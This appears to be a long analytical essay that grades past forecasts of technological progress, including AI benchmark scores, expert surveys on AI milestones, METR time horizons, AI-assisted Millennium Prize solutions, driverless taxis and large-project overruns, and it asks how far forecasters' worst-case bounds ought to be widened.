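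Some forecasters have now predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI transforming the world within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's measurable indicators had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

A better test would follow the same people for several years. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, set one up in November 2024. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), readers answer about 30 questions, half with a probability and half with a 90% range. Those who sign up get a reminder of their answers each January from 2026 to 2030.

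Fifteen ranges are too few to show reliably how often one reader's ranges miss. Five misses would be a good reason to give wider ranges, but a reader whose ranges miss 30% of the time would still have fewer than five misses about half the time. Carlini's questions are also all about AI, so one surprising year could make many ranges miss at once.

### How a ceiling distorts the record

Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 95% can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. If a forecast range extends to 100%, the score cannot exceed it. As scores approach the limit, forecasts of rapid progress therefore become safer, even if forecasters understand AI no better.

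The best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 94.8% at the end of 2024, the final result of the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The crowd's last forecast was 95%, but this close match is very weak evidence of forecasting skill, because by then the score had almost no room left to rise.

One way to reduce the distortion is to compare the odds of solving a problem. If *s* is the share of problems solved, then

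odds = *s* / (1 − *s*),

which is the number of problems solved for each one failed. The table applies this to four of the forecasts above.

| Forecast | Odds forecast | Actual odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 7.0 times too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 times too low |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 times too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 times too high |

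The error for OSWorld was almost twice as large as the one for SWE-bench Verified in percentage points, but about the same size when measured by odds. Respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

The highest possible score on a benchmark can also be lower than 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a forecast of 88% was close to the limit. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution, and the theoretical maximum is about 1.82. Some respondents forecast scores above that maximum, apparently without having checked it.

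The 100% ceiling on benchmark scores may also have raised the coverage figures for 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters whose median was near 88% probably gave ranges that reached almost to 100%, so the actual score could hardly land above them. Revenue, which has no such limit, had the lowest coverage of the seven questions.

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but the test has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Its 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, or more than three and a half doublings. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so that range covered about two years of progress, and a forecast for the end of 2026 could be wrong by a year without anyone being able to tell.

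### Whether scores stand for ability

A correct forecast of a benchmark score helps a planner only if the score reflects what AI can do outside the test. Benchmark problems can leak into training data, and scores may then partly reflect memorized answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one. The 2025 survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified may therefore have been nearly right about the score but a poor guide to how well AI could program.

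Tests also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. RE-Bench tasks are clearly defined and give quick feedback, whereas actual AI research involves many connected tasks and enormous amounts of code. In robotics, the gap is clear. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in one simulated benchmark but only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

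A benchmark may not measure the same thing over time. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecasting period, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Respondents who gave low forecasts had considered using a screen a major obstacle for AI, but many of the tasks turned out not to require it.

These problems suggest that high scores exaggerate what AI can do, but the revenue figures are evidence against this. If AI had improved only at tests, customers would have had little reason to increase their spending on it almost fivefold in a year. Revenue is an imperfect measure too, since companies may buy tools that prove less useful than they hoped.

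*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may not be on long-term, vague ones. Someone who can predict next year's MMLU score may have no special insight into when AI will match humans in general ability. The good coverage in the 2025 survey came from forecasts about a year ahead, on tests with published scores and recent trends to extend.

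## Expert dates for AI milestones

Most of the benchmark forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, but preparedness plans often depend on longer forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked AI scientists when 32 tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and 352 of them replied. For each task, they gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

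### How the 2016 forecasts scored

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023. Several of the judgments were debatable, so he gave a range of 7 to 15. The median forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be done by then, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if AI has done the task and 0 if it hasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. If all their waiting times had been 1.5 times longer or shorter, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27.

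Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts did only slightly better, which suggests they had little ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, though Levermore's method of rounding their probabilities down probably made them look a little worse than they were.

The 10% dates held up well. By Levermore's cut-off, they had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey and found that every completed task had arrived between its 10% and 90% dates. So none of the 28 tasks was done before its 10% date, though a calibrated panel would expect about three to be. If the tasks were independent, such a panel would see no early arrivals only about 5% of the time, so the experts may even have set these dates slightly too early. AI missed the only 90%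 date that had passed, as it had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

Alexander counted six tasks that came earlier than the median date and six that came later, and concluded that the experts showed no consistent bias. On a strict reading of his dates, eight were late, three of them by a year or less. But all six early tasks had a median date of 2026, and a task with that date could not yet be late in 2023. A fairer check uses only the nine tasks with median dates up to 2022. AI had done four of them by the end of that year, close to the half the experts expected.

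The experts may not have had firm dates in mind. Fifteen of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and the answers changed with the wording. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, but when the question asked for the probability of that happening within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. The gap was even larger for human-level AI. The median date was 2061 when Grace asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about machines taking over every occupation. A planner who relies on a single wording could get a bound that is decades too late or too early.

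### The unfinished tasks in late 2026

Alexander listed 21 tasks as undone in 2023. The biggest change since then has been in mathematics. The experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066 and to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. AI reached the first milestone in 2026, 40 years early. It has almost certainly reached the second too, since several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

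Some everyday language tasks have probably been feasible for a while. The experts expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur in 2023 and to read a passage aloud convincingly in 2026, and current models can very likely do both. AI had already done six of the 15 tasks with a median date of 2026, so one or two more successes would match the forecast.

Physical tasks look overdue. The experts expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. The game tasks are harder to judge, because a company whose model can prove major theorems might be able to build an Angry Birds champion within a year but has little reason to try.

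The 2016 forecasts therefore had little overall bias by 2023, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The sizes of those errors are not directly comparable. As of 2026, the laundry forecast can be shown to be at most about five years too early, because its date passed only five years ago, while the theorem forecast was 40 years too late.

### How later surveys moved the dates

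Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different respondents. The table compares median dates from the two surveys, as Alexander reports them.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Match the best Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly by 2026 |
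| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The forecast date for the median task moved three years later between the surveys, which were six years apart. The researchers seem to have done something between keeping their earlier dates, as they would have if they had seen no reason to change their minds, and giving the same waiting time again, which would have moved the dates by six years.

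By the time Alexander wrote, nine tasks had been completed before their new median dates, eight of them before their 10% dates. But three of the nine, including poker, had already been done when the researchers answered, so the researchers got those wrong because they didn't know the state of the field, not because they misjudged its future speed. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, completed another five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Since a single product completed all five, they amount to about one large underestimate of the speed of progress.

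In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the long-range dates had moved much further in one year than in the previous six. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task fell from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027, so that bound can't be judged yet.

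Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes another survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, conducted in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054.

### The panel's forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by mid-2025. That summer, members of the new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members as leading computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.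 The answers below come from the 277 experts who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which closed on 15 September 2025.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 45% or more |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 95% or more |

The median expert's 10% bound was therefore 31 December 2027, and AI beat it by more than a year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

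Alpöge said in a short statement that he had found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. No readable version exists yet. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

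### How the panel will settle the question

The panel's question could still resolve as "No" for 2027. Under the rule that Murphy and colleagues published, a "Yes" requires the Clay Institute to credibly report by the deadline that AI found a solution, or that the people who found it testify to substantial help from AI. For a joint effort, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

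The institute's rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding a prize. Several panel members cited this delay to explain their low probabilities for 2027 and 2030. The panel's rule requires only a report of a solution, not a prize, so the institute could still satisfy it in time. But an expert who gave 3% for 2027 may have been forecasting how slowly the institute would act rather than how slowly AI would improve.

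The Riemann case might also fail the requirement that AI be indispensable. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, the five judges might doubt that Alpöge needed Claude, although a different human proof wouldn't show that he could have found his own without Claude.

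Whether Alpöge's proof counts depends on the wording of the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The proof broke the panel's 10% bound, but it meets neither of Metaculus' conditions, so it does not count against this forecast. For a planner, it matters more that AI can now help solve such problems than how either question is officially resolved.

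### What the Millennium forecast shows about the panel

All 277 experts were forecasting the same event, so this counts as roughly one case of AI advancing faster than the experts' bound. AI solved the first problem within about a year of the survey, which makes the miss somewhat worse than a narrow failure of a 10% bound. If the median expert spread the 10% evenly over the period to the end of 2027, they gave success that soon about a 5% chance.

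A later forecast strengthens the case. Williams reports that in the panel's thirteenth survey, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was solved before then. The superforecasters' answers in the summer of 2025 had been similar to the experts', so they had given the first success a chance of about 10% too. If both forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of both events was 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, even though the events are related, because the second forecast should already have accounted for the first success. If the true chance had been 30% each time, the chance of both would have been 9%.

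That is fairly good evidence that the forecasts were too low, but a proper assessment of the panel's 10% bounds would also have to include the dozens of less striking questions the panel has answered.

The experts' written reasons help explain the miss. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, close to the median expert's figure for AI. They also argued that the remaining problems needed new concepts, and that AI could only apply known methods. Those who gave high probabilities stressed that mathematics is easier for AI to learn than most subjects because computers can check proofs.

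Todd, a panel member, gave only a 7% chance for 2027. He writes that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### The panel's other forecasts

The panel also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and programming. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a later survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.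 A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, so luck may have played a part.

Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd writes that most panel members expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to bring in $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

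These results suggest that the milestones AI reached sooner than the panel expected were mostly tasks with checkable answers. Todd thinks the main people who expected progress too soon were the leaders of AI companies, who predicted things within six months that took six to 18 months.

For most numerical questions, the panel asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, not 10% bounds. Murphy and colleagues estimate the tails by fitting a curve to those three numbers, and warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. An extreme bound taken from the panel therefore depends partly on the shape of that curve.

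### METR's time horizon

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, which is *h* / 4^(1/*b*).

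OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 about a one-in-four chance of success on tasks that take a person eight hours. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore often fails at two-hour tasks and sometimes succeeds at longer ones.

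In spring 2026, the median expert forecast that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implied a doubling about every seven months. In METR's recent data, time horizons had doubled about every four months, and extending that trend would have given about 6.4 hours. As with energy costs, the experts might have done better by extending the trend, though they would have had to choose the recent trend over the slower long-run one.

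In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes, already about seven times GPT-5's figure. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by then the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

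Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If the working week is a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and the gap between the two measures is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% time horizon is about 7 hours. Todd similarly wrote in October that his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 5 to 9, seemed on track. The result will therefore probably be about twice the panel's median. Any member whose upper limit was below 6 hours has probably underestimated the speed of progress, though a result at twice the median doesn't prove that the panel's ranges were too narrow.

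The panel's longer forecast also looks too slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the 7-hour estimate is roughly right, AI could pass 8 hours within weeks.

Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. A reply in tdo's discussion notes that the fastest trend line associated with *AI 2027* showed an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The actual record the following April was 1.5 hours.

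Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend could have overestimated later progress.

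Long time horizons are also weak evidence that models can do work that requires judgment. In METR's November tests, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A date for AI matching experts on well-defined software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to when it can replace a research team.

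### The virology forecast

In a 2025 study by the institute that runs the panel, most biosecurity experts predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. Tests soon showed that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done so.

AI progressed faster than forecast here, much as in the 2022 survey, in which researchers gave future dates for tasks that AI could already do. Wider ranges would have helped, and so would running the test on the newest model before asking anyone for a date. Doing well on written questions is easier than helping someone succeed in a laboratory, so the result does not show that AI could replace a virologist.

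The error still mattered because the experts thought a deadly epidemic would be much more likely after this milestone. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists on the test. Anyone who accepted those figures but thought the milestone was years away would have underestimated the current risk by a factor of five.

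## Driverless cars and large projects that arrived late

AI matched the virologists on their test years before most experts expected, but driverless cars took much longer than the companies building them had promised. These are four of the best-known promises.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
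| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Never launched |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Still far off |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First pilot in June 2025, with safety staff on board |

None of the four gave a range or a probability, so these are targets, not worst-case bounds. They are also famous because they failed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked a larger set of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true. Brooks is a strict judge because he doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it. The 18 failures also concern a single industry, so they are closer to one large error than to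 18 independent ones.

### A sceptic's earliest dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own forecasts, many of them in the form "no earlier than". Unlike the executives' promises, these are worst-case bounds, though he gave no probabilities for them.

| Milestone in the US | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026, if remote help is allowed |
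| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in part of a major city | 2032 | Arguably reached in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

Many readers thought these dates very pessimistic in 2018, and they have held up well compared with the executives' dates. But in January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one in the last row, eight years ahead of his bound.

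Brooks does not fully concede the point, because Waymo's remote staff advise cars that get stuck. He reports a common belief that this happens every few miles, but newer data from California's regulator suggest that it is much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff helped stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. That figure may leave out advice given to moving cars. Still, passengers were crossing San Francisco with no one in the driver's seat in 2024. Brooks was right to doubt the executives, but it seems fair to say that he set this limit much too late.

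### Where driverless taxis stand

The first public service came about three years after Brin's date, and general use is much further behind. Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its weekly rides rose from over 100,000 in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) to 450,000 in December 2025 and more than 500,000 in November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

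Waymo is not yet profitable. The division of Alphabet that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

Whether Waymo's expansion in 2026 was fast or slow depends on the forecast used. At the start of the year it served five cities and had promised five more, and by the end of October it had added ten. But in February, when it served six metropolitan areas and announced new funding, it was preparing to start in more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo (Waymo 2026). From then to the end of October, it added only about nine.

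Tesla's driverless fleet in Texas arrived late and then grew suddenly. Musk planned to have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running without a safety monitor in June 2026, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026). Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles registered in Texas then. By mid-November it had 1,507, more than Waymo's 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (凤凰网, 2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers, so the service has probably grown less than the number of registrations. Even so, a planner who assumed in June that the delay would continue at the same rate could have been wrong within six months.

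### Flyvbjerg's database of large projects

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the best evidence on late projects. He told CleanTechnica (2024) that it took five years to gather data on the first 258 projects, which he published in 2002. The database now holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, reproduces extracts from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, *How Big Things Get Done*. Only 8.5% of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

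If planners' estimates were fair central forecasts, about half of all projects would meet their budget and half would meet their schedule. Between a quarter and a half would meet both, depending on how often delays and extra costs occur together. Only 8.5% met both, so the estimates were too optimistic on average. Flyvbjerg also excludes inflation and measures overruns from the estimate made just before the final decision to build, which makes them look smaller. Overruns measured from earlier estimates can be several times larger.

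The averages differ enormously between types of project. *How big energy projects get done* lists Flyvbjerg's figures for energy.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% |

Nuclear plants also took 65% longer to build than planned. A Boston University study likewise found nuclear plants to be the worst energy projects. Across all types of energy project, it found an average construction cost overrun of 40% and an average delay of almost two years.

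### How long the tail is

An average overrun does not show how large the worst overruns are. Among information technology projects, 82% cost less than one and a half times their budget, but the other 18% went over budget by an average of 447%. Those projects alone add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the average overrun for all IT projects. A manager who has run five or six IT projects may well never have seen an overrun that large and will tend to plan as if none could happen.

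Flyvbjerg found that 55% of nuclear plants went over budget by at least half, and that these plants overran by 204% on average. The average for all nuclear plants was 120%, so the other 45% must have overrun by only about 17% on average. A planner who added a 17% margin based on that second group would have far too little money in most cases.

Delays have a long tail too. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) fitted a power law to the schedules of 962 IT projects. If *x* is the actual time divided by the planned time, the share of projects in the tail that take longer than *x* is

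(*x* / 1.08)^(−2.3), for *x* above 1.08.

By this formula, about 24% of the projects that run more than 8% late take at least twice as long as planned, and about 5% take at least four times as long. A bell curve fitted to the 24% figure would put the 5% figure at about one in 5,000 instead. The data are consistent with the power law, though other long-tailed curves might fit as well.

Most of the planners in Flyvbjerg's database gave a single estimate, and some had reasons to make it low, since a project that looks cheap is easier to get approved. Their record therefore shows a bias in central estimates, but not how often projects finish after a stated latest date.

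### Students who missed their own worst case

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| Date the students gave | Average time allowed | Students who finished by then |
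|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 34 days | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 49 days | 49% |

On average the students took 56 days, a week longer than their worst case. About half of them missed it.

The three researchers later described a similar study in which students gave a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 45% finished by that date.

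These results are unusually informative because each student forecast a different piece of work, so the 37 theses provide close to 37 separate observations. But the tasks were short and personal, and the students had no training in forecasting. The experiments show that people can miss a generous-looking deadline even for work they largely control, though they are weaker evidence about how often professional engineers miss such deadlines.

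### Narrow ranges or opposite biases

The missile gap and the forecasts for hydrogen and air capture are evidence against the idea that experts are simply too pessimistic about technology, since experts' latest dates would then rarely fail. The thesis experiment is more direct evidence because the students gave both ends of a range. About 11% finished before the early end and 51% after the late end, so the ranges were too early. They were also much too narrow, containing only 38% of the outcomes, when ranges from the best possible case to the worst should, taken literally, have contained all of them.

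Another possible explanation for the slow cases is that people expect their own projects to finish early, while outsiders expect new technology to come late. This would fit the car executives, the students and Brooks's date for San Francisco without any general fault in how people set ranges. But the wind experts and the vaccine specialists were insiders, and their forecasts were still too cautious.

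Overprecision therefore seems to be the more general fault, and the side on which a forecast fails depends partly on what is being forecast.

### Why some things arrive late

The first COVID-19 vaccine came early because only one of several candidates had to succeed, whereas many large projects need every part to be ready. If six independent steps each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With thirty such steps, it falls to 4%.

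Driverless cars must handle a very large number of rare situations. At California's rate of 4.9 remote interventions per 1,000 miles, an average passenger trip of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of needing one. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, so without remote help roughly a thousand of them would have got stuck every day, even though a 98% success rate would be excellent on most benchmarks.

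Rare situations can also affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but to check with remote staff in some cases. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. Stopped cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

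Physical construction causes delay mainly when builders cannot practise. A company cannot build a nuclear plant quickly, run it and then correct the design, and most plants are designed for one particular site. Japan began building its Monju reactor in 1986, finished it in 1995 and closed it after a fire the same year. The government tried repeatedly to restart it and gave up in 2016. Size alone is a poor explanation. Grist describes an older study in which bigger dams had bigger overruns, but nuclear plants overran whatever their size.

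Hardware can also progress faster than a sceptic expects. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, surprised Brooks. The company's new rocket, Starship, did not reach orbit in those eight years. SpaceX was repeating a proven design with Falcon 9 but developing a new one with Starship. Solar builders also repeat a design, which nuclear builders often cannot do.

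A lack of permission or public acceptance can stop a technology that already works most of the time. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets over traffic jams, interference with emergency crews and injuries to bystanders.

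But regulators do not always cause the delay. In June 2026, Tesla's service already covered the whole Austin area, but only about 20 of its cars there were running without a monitor, and Musk said the company was waiting for better software. Regulators can also move quickly when a delay would do harm, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines.

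## How often the bounds failed, why, and how far to widen them

The table below collects worst-case bounds from every field. It leaves out targets and central estimates, such as the car executives' promises, the chip makers' roadmaps and the 2022 hydrogen forecasts. In those examples technology advanced more slowly than predicted, so the table makes such errors look rarer than they were.

| Bound | Stated chance of a miss | Outcome | Side of the miss |
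|---|---|---|---|
| No Soviet atomic bomb before mid-1950 | None, but the wording suggests 5% at most | August 1949 | Fast |
| At least 140 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | None | 4 | Slow |
| Onshore wind costs fall by no more than 20% by 2020 | 10% | Fell 28–36% by 2019 | Fast |
| Offshore wind costs fall by no more than 20% by 2020 | 10% | Fell 28–49% by 2019 | Fast |
| No more than 81,500 reported US COVID-19 cases by 29 March 2020 | 10% | 139,061 | Fast |
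| No more than 13,000 new infections a day in England in October 2020 | None | 53,000–90,000 by 21 October | Fast |
| Twelve worst cases for Ebola deaths | None | 11 held | Fast, once |
| Seven best cases for Ebola deaths | None | 3 held | Slow, four times |
| No COVID-19 vaccine for high-risk groups before February 2021 | None | 14 December 2020 | Fast |
| No full or conditional vaccine approval before about 20 January 2021 | 10% | 21 December 2020 | Fast |
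| No one ever reads the RSA-129 message | Zero, taken literally | Read in 1994 | Fast |
| Earliest date for a quantum attack on RSA-2048, some time before 2034 | 10% | Not yet | Unsettled |
| Upper limits for four AI benchmark scores, June 2022 | 5% each | 2 held | Fast, twice |
| Ranges for five AI benchmark scores, end of 2025 | 20%, both sides together | 19% missed | Not counted by side |
| Earliest dates for 28 AI tasks, set in 2016 | 10% each | All held | None |
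| No AI help in solving a Millennium problem before 2028 | 10% | September 2026 | Fast |
| No further Millennium solution before 2027 | 10% | November 2026 | Fast |
| No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in part of a major city before 2032 | None | Arguably 2024 | Fast, disputed |
| No driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | None | 2026 | None |
| Latest dates for 37 student theses | None | 49% held | Slow |

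### What failure rate each field supports

Thirteen rows each describe a single forecast with a known outcome, and in eleven of them (85%) events moved faster than the forecast allowed. The sets of Ebola worst cases, 2022 benchmark scores and 2016 AI dates contain 44 bounds, and only three (7%) failed in this way. People tend to remember a single forecast because it failed, which probably explains much of the difference. But 7% is not a reliable general rate either, because the Ebola worst cases assumed no intervention and many of the AI tasks depend on the same advances.

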